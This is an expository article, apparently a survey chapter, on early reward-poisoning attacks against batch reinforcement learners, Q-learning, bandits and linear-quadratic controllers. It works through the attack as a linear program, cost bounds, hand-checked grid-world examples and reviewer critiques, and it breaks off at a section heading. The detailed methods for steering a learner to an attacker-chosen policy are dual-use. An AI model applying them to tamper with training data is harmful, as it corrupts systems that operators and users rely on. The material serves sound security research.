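# Early training-time attacks on batch reinforcement learning and Q-learning

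## What does it mean to attack a reinforcement learner during training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over time shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards or other data the agent learns from, so that it ends up with behaviour the attacker chose. The earliest research on such attacks, mostly from 2017 to 2020, dealt largely with agents that learn from a stored dataset and agents that run an algorithm called Q-learning. Both use the same mathematical model.

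### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

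*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a very small MDP as its first test case. In each of its two states, A and B, the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that always stays collects a total discounted reward of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. An agent that moves once and then always stays collects $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so staying is optimal by a margin of 1.

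The numbers 10 and 9 are values of the Q-function. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The optimal policy picks the action with the largest Q-value in each state. Most attacks in this literature exploit this equation. Changing $R$ changes $Q^*$, and if that gives a different action the largest Q-value in some state, the optimal policy changes too.

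### Two kinds of learner

An agent seldom knows $P$ and $R$ in advance. A batch learner (called "offline" in most recent papers) learns from a fixed set of (state, action, reward, next state) records and cannot try actions itself. Four records are enough for the two-state example: (A, stay, 1, A), (A, move, 0, B), (B, stay, 1, B) and (B, move, 0, A). For each state and action, a model-based batch learner averages the recorded rewards and counts how often each next state followed. It then solves the Bellman equation for the estimated MDP.

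Q-learning skips the model. The agent keeps a Q-table, with one number for every state and action, and revises a single entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received and $s'$ is the state it has reached, so the bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old entry. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference that is added to the old entry. The agent usually chooses its actions by the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it takes the action with the highest current Q-value, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it takes one at random, so that it keeps trying actions that look poor so far.

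Suppose the table starts at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the agent stays in A. The true reward of 1 raises the entry for staying in A to 0.5, so the greedy choice is to stay again. If an attacker changes the reward to −1 before it reaches the agent, the entry drops to −0.5 and the greedy choice becomes to move. The false reward therefore changes both the table and what the agent experiences next. A batch learner has no such feedback loop, and its attacker sees all the data at once. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls the batch attack the easier problem for this reason.

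### Training time and test time

Before 2018, most adversarial work on reinforcement learning studied attacks on agents that had finished learning. In the standard example, from the video game Pong, an attacker alters some pixels of the game image, and the trained agent mistakes the image for a different state and moves the paddle down instead of up. The attack doesn't change the policy, so the agent plays as well as before once the attacker stops altering the pixels.

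Zhang and colleagues use a running example of a training-time attack in which an agent moves along a row of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Without interference, the agent learns to walk right. The attacker falsifies rewards during learning until the agent walks left into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state. Because the fault is now in the agent's policy, the agent will keep hitting the wall after the attack ends unless it continues to learn from unaltered rewards.

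Poisoning was already familiar from supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples and the crudest attack is to change those labels. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, explains that a similar attack works against behaviour cloning, in which an agent imitates recorded actions. The attacker replaces each recorded action with the desired one. Most reinforcement learners instead work out which actions yield the most reward, so the attacker has to construct experience in which the target policy, the one the attacker has picked, really does yield the most reward. An attacker might tamper with the states the agent perceives or the actions it sends out, but most of the early theory concerns rewards.

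### Paying an agent to change its policy

The problem of finding rewards that make a chosen policy optimal predates the attacks and began as a question about incentives. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an interested party, such as a teacher or an online shop, that wants an agent to follow a particular policy but cannot give it orders. The party can attach a payment $\Delta(s)$ to each state, and the agent plans with respect to $R+\Delta$. Payments cannot be negative, and their expected discounted total is capped.

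Zhang and Parkes showed that a linear program finds the cheapest payments. Once the target policy is fixed, the value of each state is a linear function of the rewards, $V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transitions under that policy. The requirement that no other action does better then becomes a list of linear inequalities. Zhang and Parkes also required the target action to be better by a small positive amount, since an agent facing a tie might choose another action. Later attacks kept this margin. A poisoning attack can use nearly the same program, with falsified rewards in place of the payments. The moral difference is that the agent in policy teaching really receives what it is promised.

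According to a footnote in the same paper, which policies an attacker can induce depends on whether rewards may vary with the action or only with the state. In the two-state example, if rewards depend only on the state, staying is best in A only if A is worth at least as much as B, and staying is best in B only if B is worth at least as much as A. Both conditions hold only when the states are worth the same, so no choice of rewards can make the agent strictly prefer to stay in both. If rewards may also depend on the action, the attacker can induce any policy by giving the same positive reward for every action that matches it and zero for the rest.

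A companion paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), drops the fixed target policy. The interested party has its own reward function and looks for the policy that serves it best among those it can induce within its budget. In the paper's example, a child walks from school to the park and stays there, and the parents have a limited budget for getting the child home. In most of the generated instances, the budget was enough to get the child to go home after visiting the park, but it was rarely enough to get the child to go straight home. Choosing among policies makes the problem NP-hard (no known method solves every large case efficiently), which Zhang and Parkes proved by encoding the knapsack problem in it. Their solver took four to seven minutes on instances with 20 states.

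Both papers also consider a party who does not know the agent's rewards. In each round, the party guesses the rewards, offers incentives that would work if the guess were right, watches what the agent does, and rules out every reward function inconsistent with the response. In the child experiments, the best version of this search needed fewer than seven rounds on average. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) returned to the goal of inducing a pre-specified policy and gave conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

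The agent in policy teaching plans rather than learns. It knows its environment and computes its best response to the incentives, and Zhang and Parkes left learning agents to future work. Ideas later passed from reward poisoning back to policy teaching as well. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes its teaching problem as a dual of reward poisoning. In that teaching problem, the designer steers the agent towards any member of an acceptable set of policies.

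### Changing rewards without changing the policy

Designers of reinforcement learners had for years altered rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and had found that it can go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a row of states in which every step has a reward of -1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns -1. Without discounting, the learner then does better by moving back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip, than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

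The remedy, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, is to give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and to restrict the extra reward to

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With potentials rising by 3 at each step along the row, a step forward gains 3, a step back loses 3, and a round trip gains nothing. The proof that the optimal policy survives is short. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation. The result is the Bellman equation of the modified MDP, with

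$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^*_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The values of all actions available in a state shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. (Without discounting, the proof has to treat the final state separately.) Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, except rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, can make the agent's policy suboptimal in some MDP.

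The theorem implies that an attacker wastes effort on any part of a reward change that has the potential form, because that part leaves the optimal policy unchanged, however large it is. The size of a reward change is therefore a poor guide to its harm. Ma and colleagues distinguish shaping from poisoning by aim. Shaping is meant to get the learner to the same optimal policy sooner, while poisoning is meant to get it to a different policy with as little change to the rewards as possible.

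### Bandits, where the attacks began

The first reward-poisoning attacks to come with proofs targeted learners in multi-armed bandits, which are simpler than MDPs because they have only one state. The learner repeatedly chooses one of $K$ actions, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward, and tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. News sites use bandit algorithms to choose articles, and advertisers use them to choose ads.

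*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the world and the learner. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the resulting reward, and may subtract any amount before passing the reward on. An attacker who knew each arm's true average reward could easily steer the learner to a target arm by subtracting just enough from every other arm's rewards to put its average below the target's. A learner with low regret soon settles on the target arm, after which the attacker rarely needs to change a reward. Raising the target arm's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to do so in almost every round, because the learner would be pulling that arm almost every time.

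Jun and colleagues did nearly as well without knowing the averages. Subtracting a fixed amount works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm, and the attacker does not know this gap. Their attack therefore estimates the gaps as it goes. Against $\varepsilon$-greedy, it lowers each non-target reward just enough to keep the learner's running average for that arm below the target's by a set margin. The margin is twice a confidence width, which shrinks as the learner pulls the target more often. The total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. In a simulation with two arms, the attacked learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. Against UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the averages of rarely tried arms, the attack forced the learner to pull the target in all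 but 2 of 10 million rounds.

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extended this in two directions. Their offline attacker waits until the learner has stored a batch of rewards and then looks for the smallest change, in squared terms, that puts the target arm ahead by a margin $\xi$:

$$\min \sum_a \lVert \epsilon_a \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde\mu_{a^*} \ge \tilde\mu_a + \xi \ \text{ for every other arm } a,$$

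where $\epsilon_a$ is the change to arm $a$'s stored rewards and $\tilde\mu_a$ their average afterwards. This version is for $\varepsilon$-greedy; UCB and Thompson sampling, which draws at random from its estimates, need different constraints. With five arms, 1,000 stored rewards and the worst arm as target, all 1,000 trials succeeded. The change, relative to the size of the original rewards, stayed under 10% for $\varepsilon$-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. UCB is presumably cheap to attack because its bonus already holds the neglected arms close to the leader.

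Their online attack requires the attacker to know only that the learner's regret grows logarithmically, not which algorithm it runs. Against UCB, it had to change the rewards by a much larger total than the attack Jun and colleagues had tailored to that algorithm, though against $\varepsilon$-greedy the two totals were close. The results also depend on whether the attacker sees the learner's choice before changing the reward. Liu and Shroff's attacker does, whereas the robust bandit algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues built in 2018 assumes an attacker who must commit beforehand. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total change needed against UCB to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$ and gave the first lower bound on it.

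### What states and delay add

In a bandit, each arm's value is its own average reward, so the attacker can deal with the arms one at a time. This doesn't work in an MDP, because the Bellman equation makes an action's value depend on the values of later states. In the example with states A and B, suppose the attacker wants the agent to move when it is in A, does not care what it does in B, and lowers only the rewards for staying. Cutting the reward for staying in A by slightly more than 0.1 is enough, whereas in a bandit the cut would have to exceed 1, the difference between the immediate rewards. The rewards from B onward are worth 10, so moving there is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Staying once and then moving is worth the reward for staying plus $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so moving is better whenever the reward for staying is below 0.9.

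Now suppose the attacker also wants the agent to move in B. Moving from A was attractive because the agent could then collect rewards by staying in B, which the new target policy rules out. An agent that always moves earns nothing, so the attacker has to push the reward for staying below zero in both states, a cut of more than 1 in each. The cut needed in A is now ten times larger because of what the attacker wants in B. An attacker on an MDP therefore has to solve for all the states together, as Ma and colleagues did for stored datasets in 2019.

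Delay also affects which of the learner's estimates an online attacker can change. A bandit learner can pull any arm in any round, but a Q-learning agent must visit a state before a false reward there can change its Q-table, and the states it visits depend on that table, which the attacker is corrupting.

### Who could alter the rewards

Ordinary users have the easiest access to a learner's rewards. Recommender systems often treat clicks, purchases or viewing time as rewards, and conversational systems may use the user's apparent mood or the length of the chat. Zhang and colleagues imagine a hostile user who responds angrily to a chatbot's compliment, which the system records as a negative reward. They also cite the real case of Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay is good evidence that users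 can corrupt a system that learns from them. It is weaker evidence for the attacks in these papers, which calculate each false reward, because a user controls only the feedback on their own visits and normally can't see the Q-table or anyone else's rewards.

An attacker inside the data pipeline can do more. Jun and colleagues point out that large systems choose actions, collect rewards and update the policy in separate places. An attacker could intervene when the system matches a reward to its action, or when it sends the pair to the module that updates the policy. Liu and Shroff give the example of a news site that logs clicks by day and retrains at night, so an attacker could edit a day's rewards at once. Both teams ran their attacks only in simulation, so the argument that an attacker could get this access rests on how such systems are built.

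An attacker can also target a physical agent's sensors. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) describes how a self-driving car perceives both its state and its reward through sensors, whose readings may not match reality. If the reward depends on the measured distance to the destination, an attacker who can spoof that measurement can change the reward without touching the software. The same false reading may well distort the perceived state too, which does not happen in attacks on rewards alone.

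In batch learning, the attacker can also be someone who contributes to a shared dataset. Demontis and colleagues see the promise of offline learning in its use of large existing datasets, and anyone who supplies records to such a dataset also supplies the rewards in them. Ma and colleagues let their attacker rewrite any reward in the file, which fits an intruder or a dishonest curator better than one contributor among many. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies bandits that start from stored data and then continue to learn online. Its attacker is closer to a contributor, since it leaves the genuine records alone and injects fake ones whose rewards must stay within bounds.

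## How does changing stored rewards force a batch learner onto a chosen policy?

An attacker who can write to a stored dataset can change any reward in it before the learner reads it. In the attack Ma and colleagues studied, the attacker picks a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the learner adopt it. They solved this problem for two learners, one that keeps its estimates in a table and one that controls a physical system such as a vehicle.

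### The learner and what the attacker may change

The tabular learner first estimates its environment from $T$ records. If $n_{s,a}$ of those records show the agent taking action $a$ in state $s$, the estimates are

$$\hat R(s,a) = \frac{1}{n_{s,a}}\sum_{t:\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a} r_t, \qquad \hat P(s'|s,a) = \frac{\text{number of those records that end in } s'}{n_{s,a}}.$$

Control theorists call planning with $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ certainty equivalence, because the learner treats its estimates as if they were certain. Every action has to appear at least once in every state, or some of the averages would be undefined.

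The attacker can read the whole dataset and knows the learner's algorithm. It may replace any reward with any number, but leaves the recorded states and actions alone. This restriction makes the problem much easier to solve because the estimate $\hat P$ depends only on states and actions, so the attacker can compute it once and treat it as a constant.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $r^0$ for the original rewards and $r$ for the false ones. The attacker solves

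$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha \quad \text{such that} \quad \{\pi^\dagger\} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_{\tau\ge 0}\gamma^\tau \hat R\big(s_\tau,\pi(s_\tau)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat R$ now averages the false rewards. The attacker also chooses the norm. With $\alpha=1$ the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, with $\alpha=2$ it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and with $\alpha=\infty$ it is the largest single change. The braces around $\pi^\dagger$ mean that it must be the only optimal policy.

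The attacker's minimisation contains the learner's maximisation, so this is a two-level problem. Solving it directly would require the attacker to solve a whole MDP to check each candidate set of rewards. The difficulty comes from the maximum in the Bellman equation, which is not a linear function of the Q-values. But the attacker already knows which action should have the highest Q-value in each state, so Ma and colleagues replace $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ with $Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$ and add the constraint that the target action has the highest Q-value in every state.

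That requirement needs a margin. If the target action only has to be strictly better than the others, there is no cheapest attack. The attacker can keep trimming the changes and get ever closer to a tie, but the tie itself is a failure. Requiring the target action to win by at least a fixed $\varepsilon>0$ puts the boundary inside the set of successful attacks, so that a minimum exists. Write $V(s)$ for $Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$, the value of the target action in state $s$. The problem becomes

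$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{r,\hat R,Q}\quad & \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha\\
\text{such that}\quad & \hat R(s,a)=\frac{1}{n_{s,a}}\sum_{t:\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a} r_t,\\
& \hat R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\hat P(s'|s,a),\\
& V(s)\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).
\end{aligned}$$

All the constraints are linear and the objective is convex for any $\alpha\ge1$, so standard software finds the global minimum. Zhang and Parkes had earlier obtained a linear program for policy teaching in the same way, by fixing the target policy first. Because the program requires a margin of $\varepsilon$, it excludes attacks that would succeed by less, so its solution can change the rewards more than necessary.

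### Why every target policy is within reach

Ma and colleagues proved that this program always has a solution, whatever the target policy. The proof uses the one-to-one map that exists between reward functions and Q-tables when the transition probabilities are fixed.

One direction of the map is the usual one. Given rewards $R$, start from any Q-table and apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it over and over. Each application shrinks the largest difference between any two tables by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so every starting table converges to the same limit. Each reward function therefore has exactly one Q-table. In the other direction, take any table of numbers $Q$ at all and rearrange the Bellman equation:

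$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This gives exactly one reward function, and $Q$ is its optimal Q-table. An attacker can therefore write down the desired Q-values first and read off the rewards that produce them. (*IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for imitating demonstrations, relies on a similar map for a fixed policy, so that it can learn Q-values directly instead of searching over rewards.)

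To show that an attacker can make the learner adopt any target policy, Ma and colleagues set $Q(s,a)=\varepsilon$ for the target action in every state and $Q(s,a)=0$ for every other action. The target action then has the highest value in each state, by a margin of exactly $\varepsilon$. Since that highest value is always $\varepsilon$, the formula above gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for each target action and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for every other action. When the attacker replaces the rewards throughout the file with these two values, the learner adopts $\pi^\dagger$.

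A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ma and colleagues found it fairly obvious that someone with full control over the rewards can bring about any policy. The proof is short, and it depends on the table having a separate entry for every state and action. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves for online learners that an attacker with a limited budget cannot induce every policy when rewards must be a linear function of features of the state and action. In the tabular case, the open question is how much the rewards must change to induce a given policy.

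### The two-state example by hand

In the example with states A and B, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, so the Q-values before poisoning are 10 for staying and 9 for moving. Ma and colleagues chose "always move" as the target policy and set the margin to $\varepsilon=1$ and the norm to $\alpha=2$.

The two states are mirror images, so the cheapest attack treats them alike. Call the false reward for staying $x$ and the false reward for moving $y$. An agent that always moves collects $y$ at every step, which is worth $y/(1-0.9)=10y$. Staying once and then always moving is worth $x+0.9\times10y=x+9y$. The difference is $y-x$, so the margin constraint is simply

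$$y-x\ge 1.$$

In the original data $y-x=-1$, so the attacker has to raise this difference by 2. Splitting the change evenly between $x$ and $y$ minimizes its Euclidean norm, so the attacker lowers $x$ from 1 to 0 and raises $y$ from 0 to 1. This swaps the rewards for staying and moving, as well as their Q-values. Four rewards change by 1 each, so the Euclidean norm of the total change is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$.

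An attacker who only lowered the rewards for staying would have to cut each of them by 2, a change of $\sqrt{4+4}\approx2.83$ in the Euclidean norm. The general construction from the feasibility proof sets the rewards to 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying, a change of about 2.69 in the same norm. With $\alpha=1$, cutting only the two rewards for staying gives a total change of 4, the same as the swap, but changes only half the records. The choice of norm therefore affects which attacks count as small, and sums of absolute changes tend to favour attacks that change few records.

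For a general margin $\varepsilon$, the difference has to change by $1+\varepsilon$, which is also the cost. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the cost approaches 1 but never reaches it, because at exactly 1 the agent is indifferent between staying and moving. Half of the cost of 2 in this example therefore comes from the margin of 1 that Ma and colleagues chose.

### What drives the cost

An attacker can estimate the cost before solving anything. Let $Q^0$ be the Q-table that the learner would compute from the clean data, and define

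$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\max_{s}\Big[\max_{a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)}Q^0(s,a)-Q^0(s,\pi^\dagger(s))+\varepsilon\Big]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This is the amount by which the target action trails the best alternative in the state where it does worst, plus the margin. Theorem 2 of Ma and colleagues bounds the cost of the optimal attack from both sides:

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,\big(\min_{s,a}n_{s,a}\big)^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \lVert r^*-r^0\rVert_\alpha\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

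The upper bound comes from an attack that raises the clean Q-value of every target action by $\Delta/2$ and lowers every other Q-value by $\Delta/2$. In every state, the target action's Q-value then exceeds the others by at least $\varepsilon$, and the map from Q-tables to rewards gives the rewards to write. Each reward changes by at most the change in its own Q-value plus $\gamma$ times the change in the value of the next state, so by at most $(1+\gamma)\Delta/2$. If all $T$ records change by that much, the norm of the change equals the right-hand side of the bound.

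The lower bound comes from the state where the target action does worst. For it to win there by $\varepsilon$, either its Q-value must rise by at least $\Delta/2$ or its rival's must fall by at least $\Delta/2$. A reward change that recurs at every step can shift a Q-value by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its size, so at least one average reward must change by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$. The learner uses only averages, so the attacker must in effect shift all the records behind that average. Ma and colleagues show that shifting them all by the same amount never requires a larger overall change than any other way of moving the average.

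In the two-state example, $\Delta=10-9+1=2$. The lower bound is $\tfrac12\times0.1\times2\times1=0.1$, the upper bound is $\tfrac12\times1.9\times2\times\sqrt4=3.8$, and the true cost is 2. The attack used to derive the upper bound is optimal here, since it changes the Q-values from 10 and 9 to 9 and 10. The bound is nearly twice the true cost because it allows for later states' values shifting against the attacker, but here the best value in each state remains 10.

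The bounds differ by a factor of 38 in this tiny case. The ratio $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ alone accounts for a factor of 19, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it would account for 199. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the cost depends on than for predicting its size. Both bounds are proportional to $\Delta$. The cost also grows with the amount of data, at most on the order of $T$ for $\alpha=1$ and $\sqrt T$ for $\alpha=2$, while for $\alpha=\infty$ the bounds do not depend on $T$. However, more data does not make a learner proportionally safer, because duplicating every record multiplies the cost and the norm of the original rewards by the same factor.

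$\Delta$ depends only on the worst state, so it doesn't reflect how many states the attacker wants to change. Suppose the target in the example is to move in A but stay in B. $\Delta$ is still 2 and the bounds are the same, but solving the program gives a cost of only about 0.82. The optimal attack lowers the reward for staying in A from 1 to about 0.40, raises the reward for moving in A to 0.06, and raises the reward for staying in B from 1 to 1.54. Almost half of the total change is in B, even though the attacker doesn't want to change what the agent does there, because the extra reward makes B a better place to move to.

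### Reward shaping on the same records

For comparison, Ma and colleagues applied reward shaping to the four records. They used each state's optimal value, which is 10 for both states, as the potential. The shaping term is then $\gamma\times10-10=-1$ for every record, regardless of the action.

| Rewards | Staying | Moving | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
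| Poisoned | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Shaped | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Shaping lowers both Q-values by 10, so staying remains better by 1, as follows from the theorem of Ng and colleagues. It also changes four rewards by 1 each, so its Euclidean size is 2, the same as the poisoning's. The two changes differ only in the sign of the adjustment to the reward for moving. A check on the total size of reward changes would not distinguish them, although only the poisoning changes what the agent does.

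The comparison also shows how shaping can speed up learning. Value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly, starts here from a table of zeros. With the original rewards, each pass moves the values a tenth of the remaining distance towards 10 and 9, whereas with the shaped rewards they reach 0 and −1 after a single pass. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the 1999 theorem by working out all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

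### Two grid worlds

Ma and colleagues next attacked learners in two small mazes. They used one record for each action in each cell, a margin of 0.1 and the Euclidean norm. In the first maze, the agent has to get from S to G. Entering a white cell gives a reward of −1, entering a gray cell gives −10, and reaching G gives 2. After that, the agent stays at G and earns 0 whatever it does. The clean policy takes a long detour over white cells, and the attacker wants the agent to take a shortcut through two gray ones. Elsewhere, the target policy is the same as the clean policy.

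The attack succeeded with changes to the rewards that had a norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, a doctoral dissertation (Ma, 2021), shows each change. The attack lowered eleven rewards along the detour. The reduction was 0.572 for the first move and shrank by a tenth with each later move, to 0.200 for the last. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, so changing the early ones has the most effect. The attack also raised five rewards. The largest increase by far, 2.139, was for the action "up" at G, where the agent has already finished its task.

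In its sparse version ($\alpha=1$), the attack changed only one stored reward, raising the reward for "up" at G from 0 to 3.27. The learner therefore expects 3.27 at every step from then on once it reaches G. Both routes lead to G, but the shortcut gets there sooner, and arriving earlier now outweighs the two rewards of −10 along the way.

The size of the change can be checked by hand. The published figures fit a discount factor of 0.9, a short cut of four moves and a detour of twelve. On the original rewards, the detour is worth

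$$-(1+0.9+\dots+0.9^{10})+2\times0.9^{11}\approx-6.23,$$

and the short cut is worth $-10-9-0.81+1.46\approx-18.35$. The attacker has to make up the gap of 12.12 and the margin of 0.1. A payment of $\delta$ at every step after arrival is worth $10\times0.9^{4}\,\delta=6.56\,\delta$ to an agent that takes the short cut and $10\times0.9^{12}\,\delta=2.82\,\delta$ to one that takes the detour, a difference of $3.74\,\delta$. Dividing 12.22 by 3.74 gives 3.27.

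This attack is efficient, but it depends on how the experiment represents the end of the task. The dataset records the agent acting at G after it arrives, and the learner plans as if the agent will keep acting there forever. Many reinforcement learning programs instead end the episode at the goal and store nothing afterwards. The attacker would then have no reward at G to change and would have to make larger changes along the routes.

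The second maze has two exits, G1 with a reward of 1 and G2 with a reward of 2. G2 is farther away and each step subtracts 1, so the clean policy goes to G1. A dense attack redirected the agent to G2 with a change whose norm was 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. It altered 49 of the 124 rewards, none by more than 0.262. A sparse attack altered 12, with a total change of 1.05, compared with 121 for the original rewards. Many of the 49 changes are tiny and lie away from both routes, probably because the target action has to beat the others by the margin in every cell, including cells the agent will never visit and cells from which two paths are equally short.

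The ratio of the attack's cost to the norm of the original rewards can be misleading. The NeurIPS reviewer who thought the result obvious pointed out that adding a large constant to all the rewards changes this ratio but not the policy. In the two-state example, the cost is 2 and the original norm is 1.41. If every reward were higher by 1,000, the cost and the clean policy would stay the same, but the ratio would drop to about 0.1%. The reviewer suggested dividing by the spread of the rewards around their mean instead.

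Another reviewer found the experiments underwhelming because the problems were so small, and asked whether the optimisation would scale. The program grows linearly, with one equation and at most one margin constraint for each state-action pair, so the second maze needs 124 equations and 93 margin constraints. Requiring a table is a tighter limit, since few real problems have a state space small enough to list. An additional opinion that the conference passed on to Ma and colleagues was that offline learning with such simple algorithms was far from real applications and that the paper should have justified its scenario better.

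### A controller instead of a table

The second learner has infinitely many states and actions. It runs a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method in control engineering, for a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise:

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t.$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are vectors, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle and the force on it. Instead of a reward, control engineers usually speak of a loss, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and they take it to be quadratic:

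$$L(s,a)=\tfrac12 s^\top Ds+d^\top s+\tfrac12 a^\top Ea+c.$$

The matrix $D$ penalises distance from the desired state, $E$ penalises effort, and $d$ shifts the desired state away from the origin. (Textbooks call the two matrices $Q$ and $R$, but those letters already have other meanings in reinforcement learning.) The learner uses least squares to fit $A$ and $B$ to the recorded states and actions, and $D$, $E$, $d$ and $c$ to the recorded rewards. It requires $D$ to be positive semidefinite, so that deviation is never rewarded, and $E$ to be positive definite by a margin, so that effort is always penalised.

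The optimal policy for such a problem is itself linear, $a=Ks+k$, with

$$K=-\gamma(E+\gamma B^\top XB)^{-1}B^\top XA,\qquad k=-\gamma(E+\gamma B^\top XB)^{-1}B^\top x.$$

The matrix $X$ and the vector $x$ describe the long-run loss from each starting state. They play the role that the Q-table played before, and they satisfy

$$X=D+\gamma A^\top X(A+BK),\qquad x=d+\gamma(A+BK)^\top x.$$

The first of these, with the formula for $K$ put in, is the Riccati equation.

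### Which controllers an attacker can reach

In the tabular case the attacker could have any policy. Here the learner will only ever produce linear policies, and only those linear policies that are optimal for some loss of the permitted kind. A system with a single number as its state shows how much this excludes. Let $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$, with no noise. The formula for $K$ becomes

$$K=-\frac{\gamma X}{E+\gamma X},$$

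and since $X$ cannot be negative and $E$ must be positive, $K$ always lies between −1 and 0. An attacker can make the controller sluggish or brisk, but cannot get $K=-1.5$. With that gain, a state of 1 would jump to −0.5, then to 0.25, and so on. It would settle down perfectly well, but a controller with $K=-0.5$ gets equally close to zero at each step with a third of the effort, so no quadratic loss makes the overshooting controller optimal.

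Rudolf Kalman raised the general form of this question in 1964, asking when a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic loss. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, answered it for the attacker's setting with conditions on $K$ alone. If $K$ is reachable, so is every constant $k$, because the attacker can choose $d$ freely. They also state that a $K$ that fails to stabilise the system, letting the state grow without limit, is never optimal. With a discount factor below 1, however, such a $K$ can be optimal if discounting shrinks the losses faster than the growing state increases them.

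Ma and colleagues choose a target policy that is guaranteed to be reachable. Their attacker makes up a quadratic loss function, solves the regulator problem for it with the learner's own estimates of $A$ and $B$, and takes the resulting policy as the target. This limits the attacker to goals that a quadratic loss can express.

### Making the controller's problem convex

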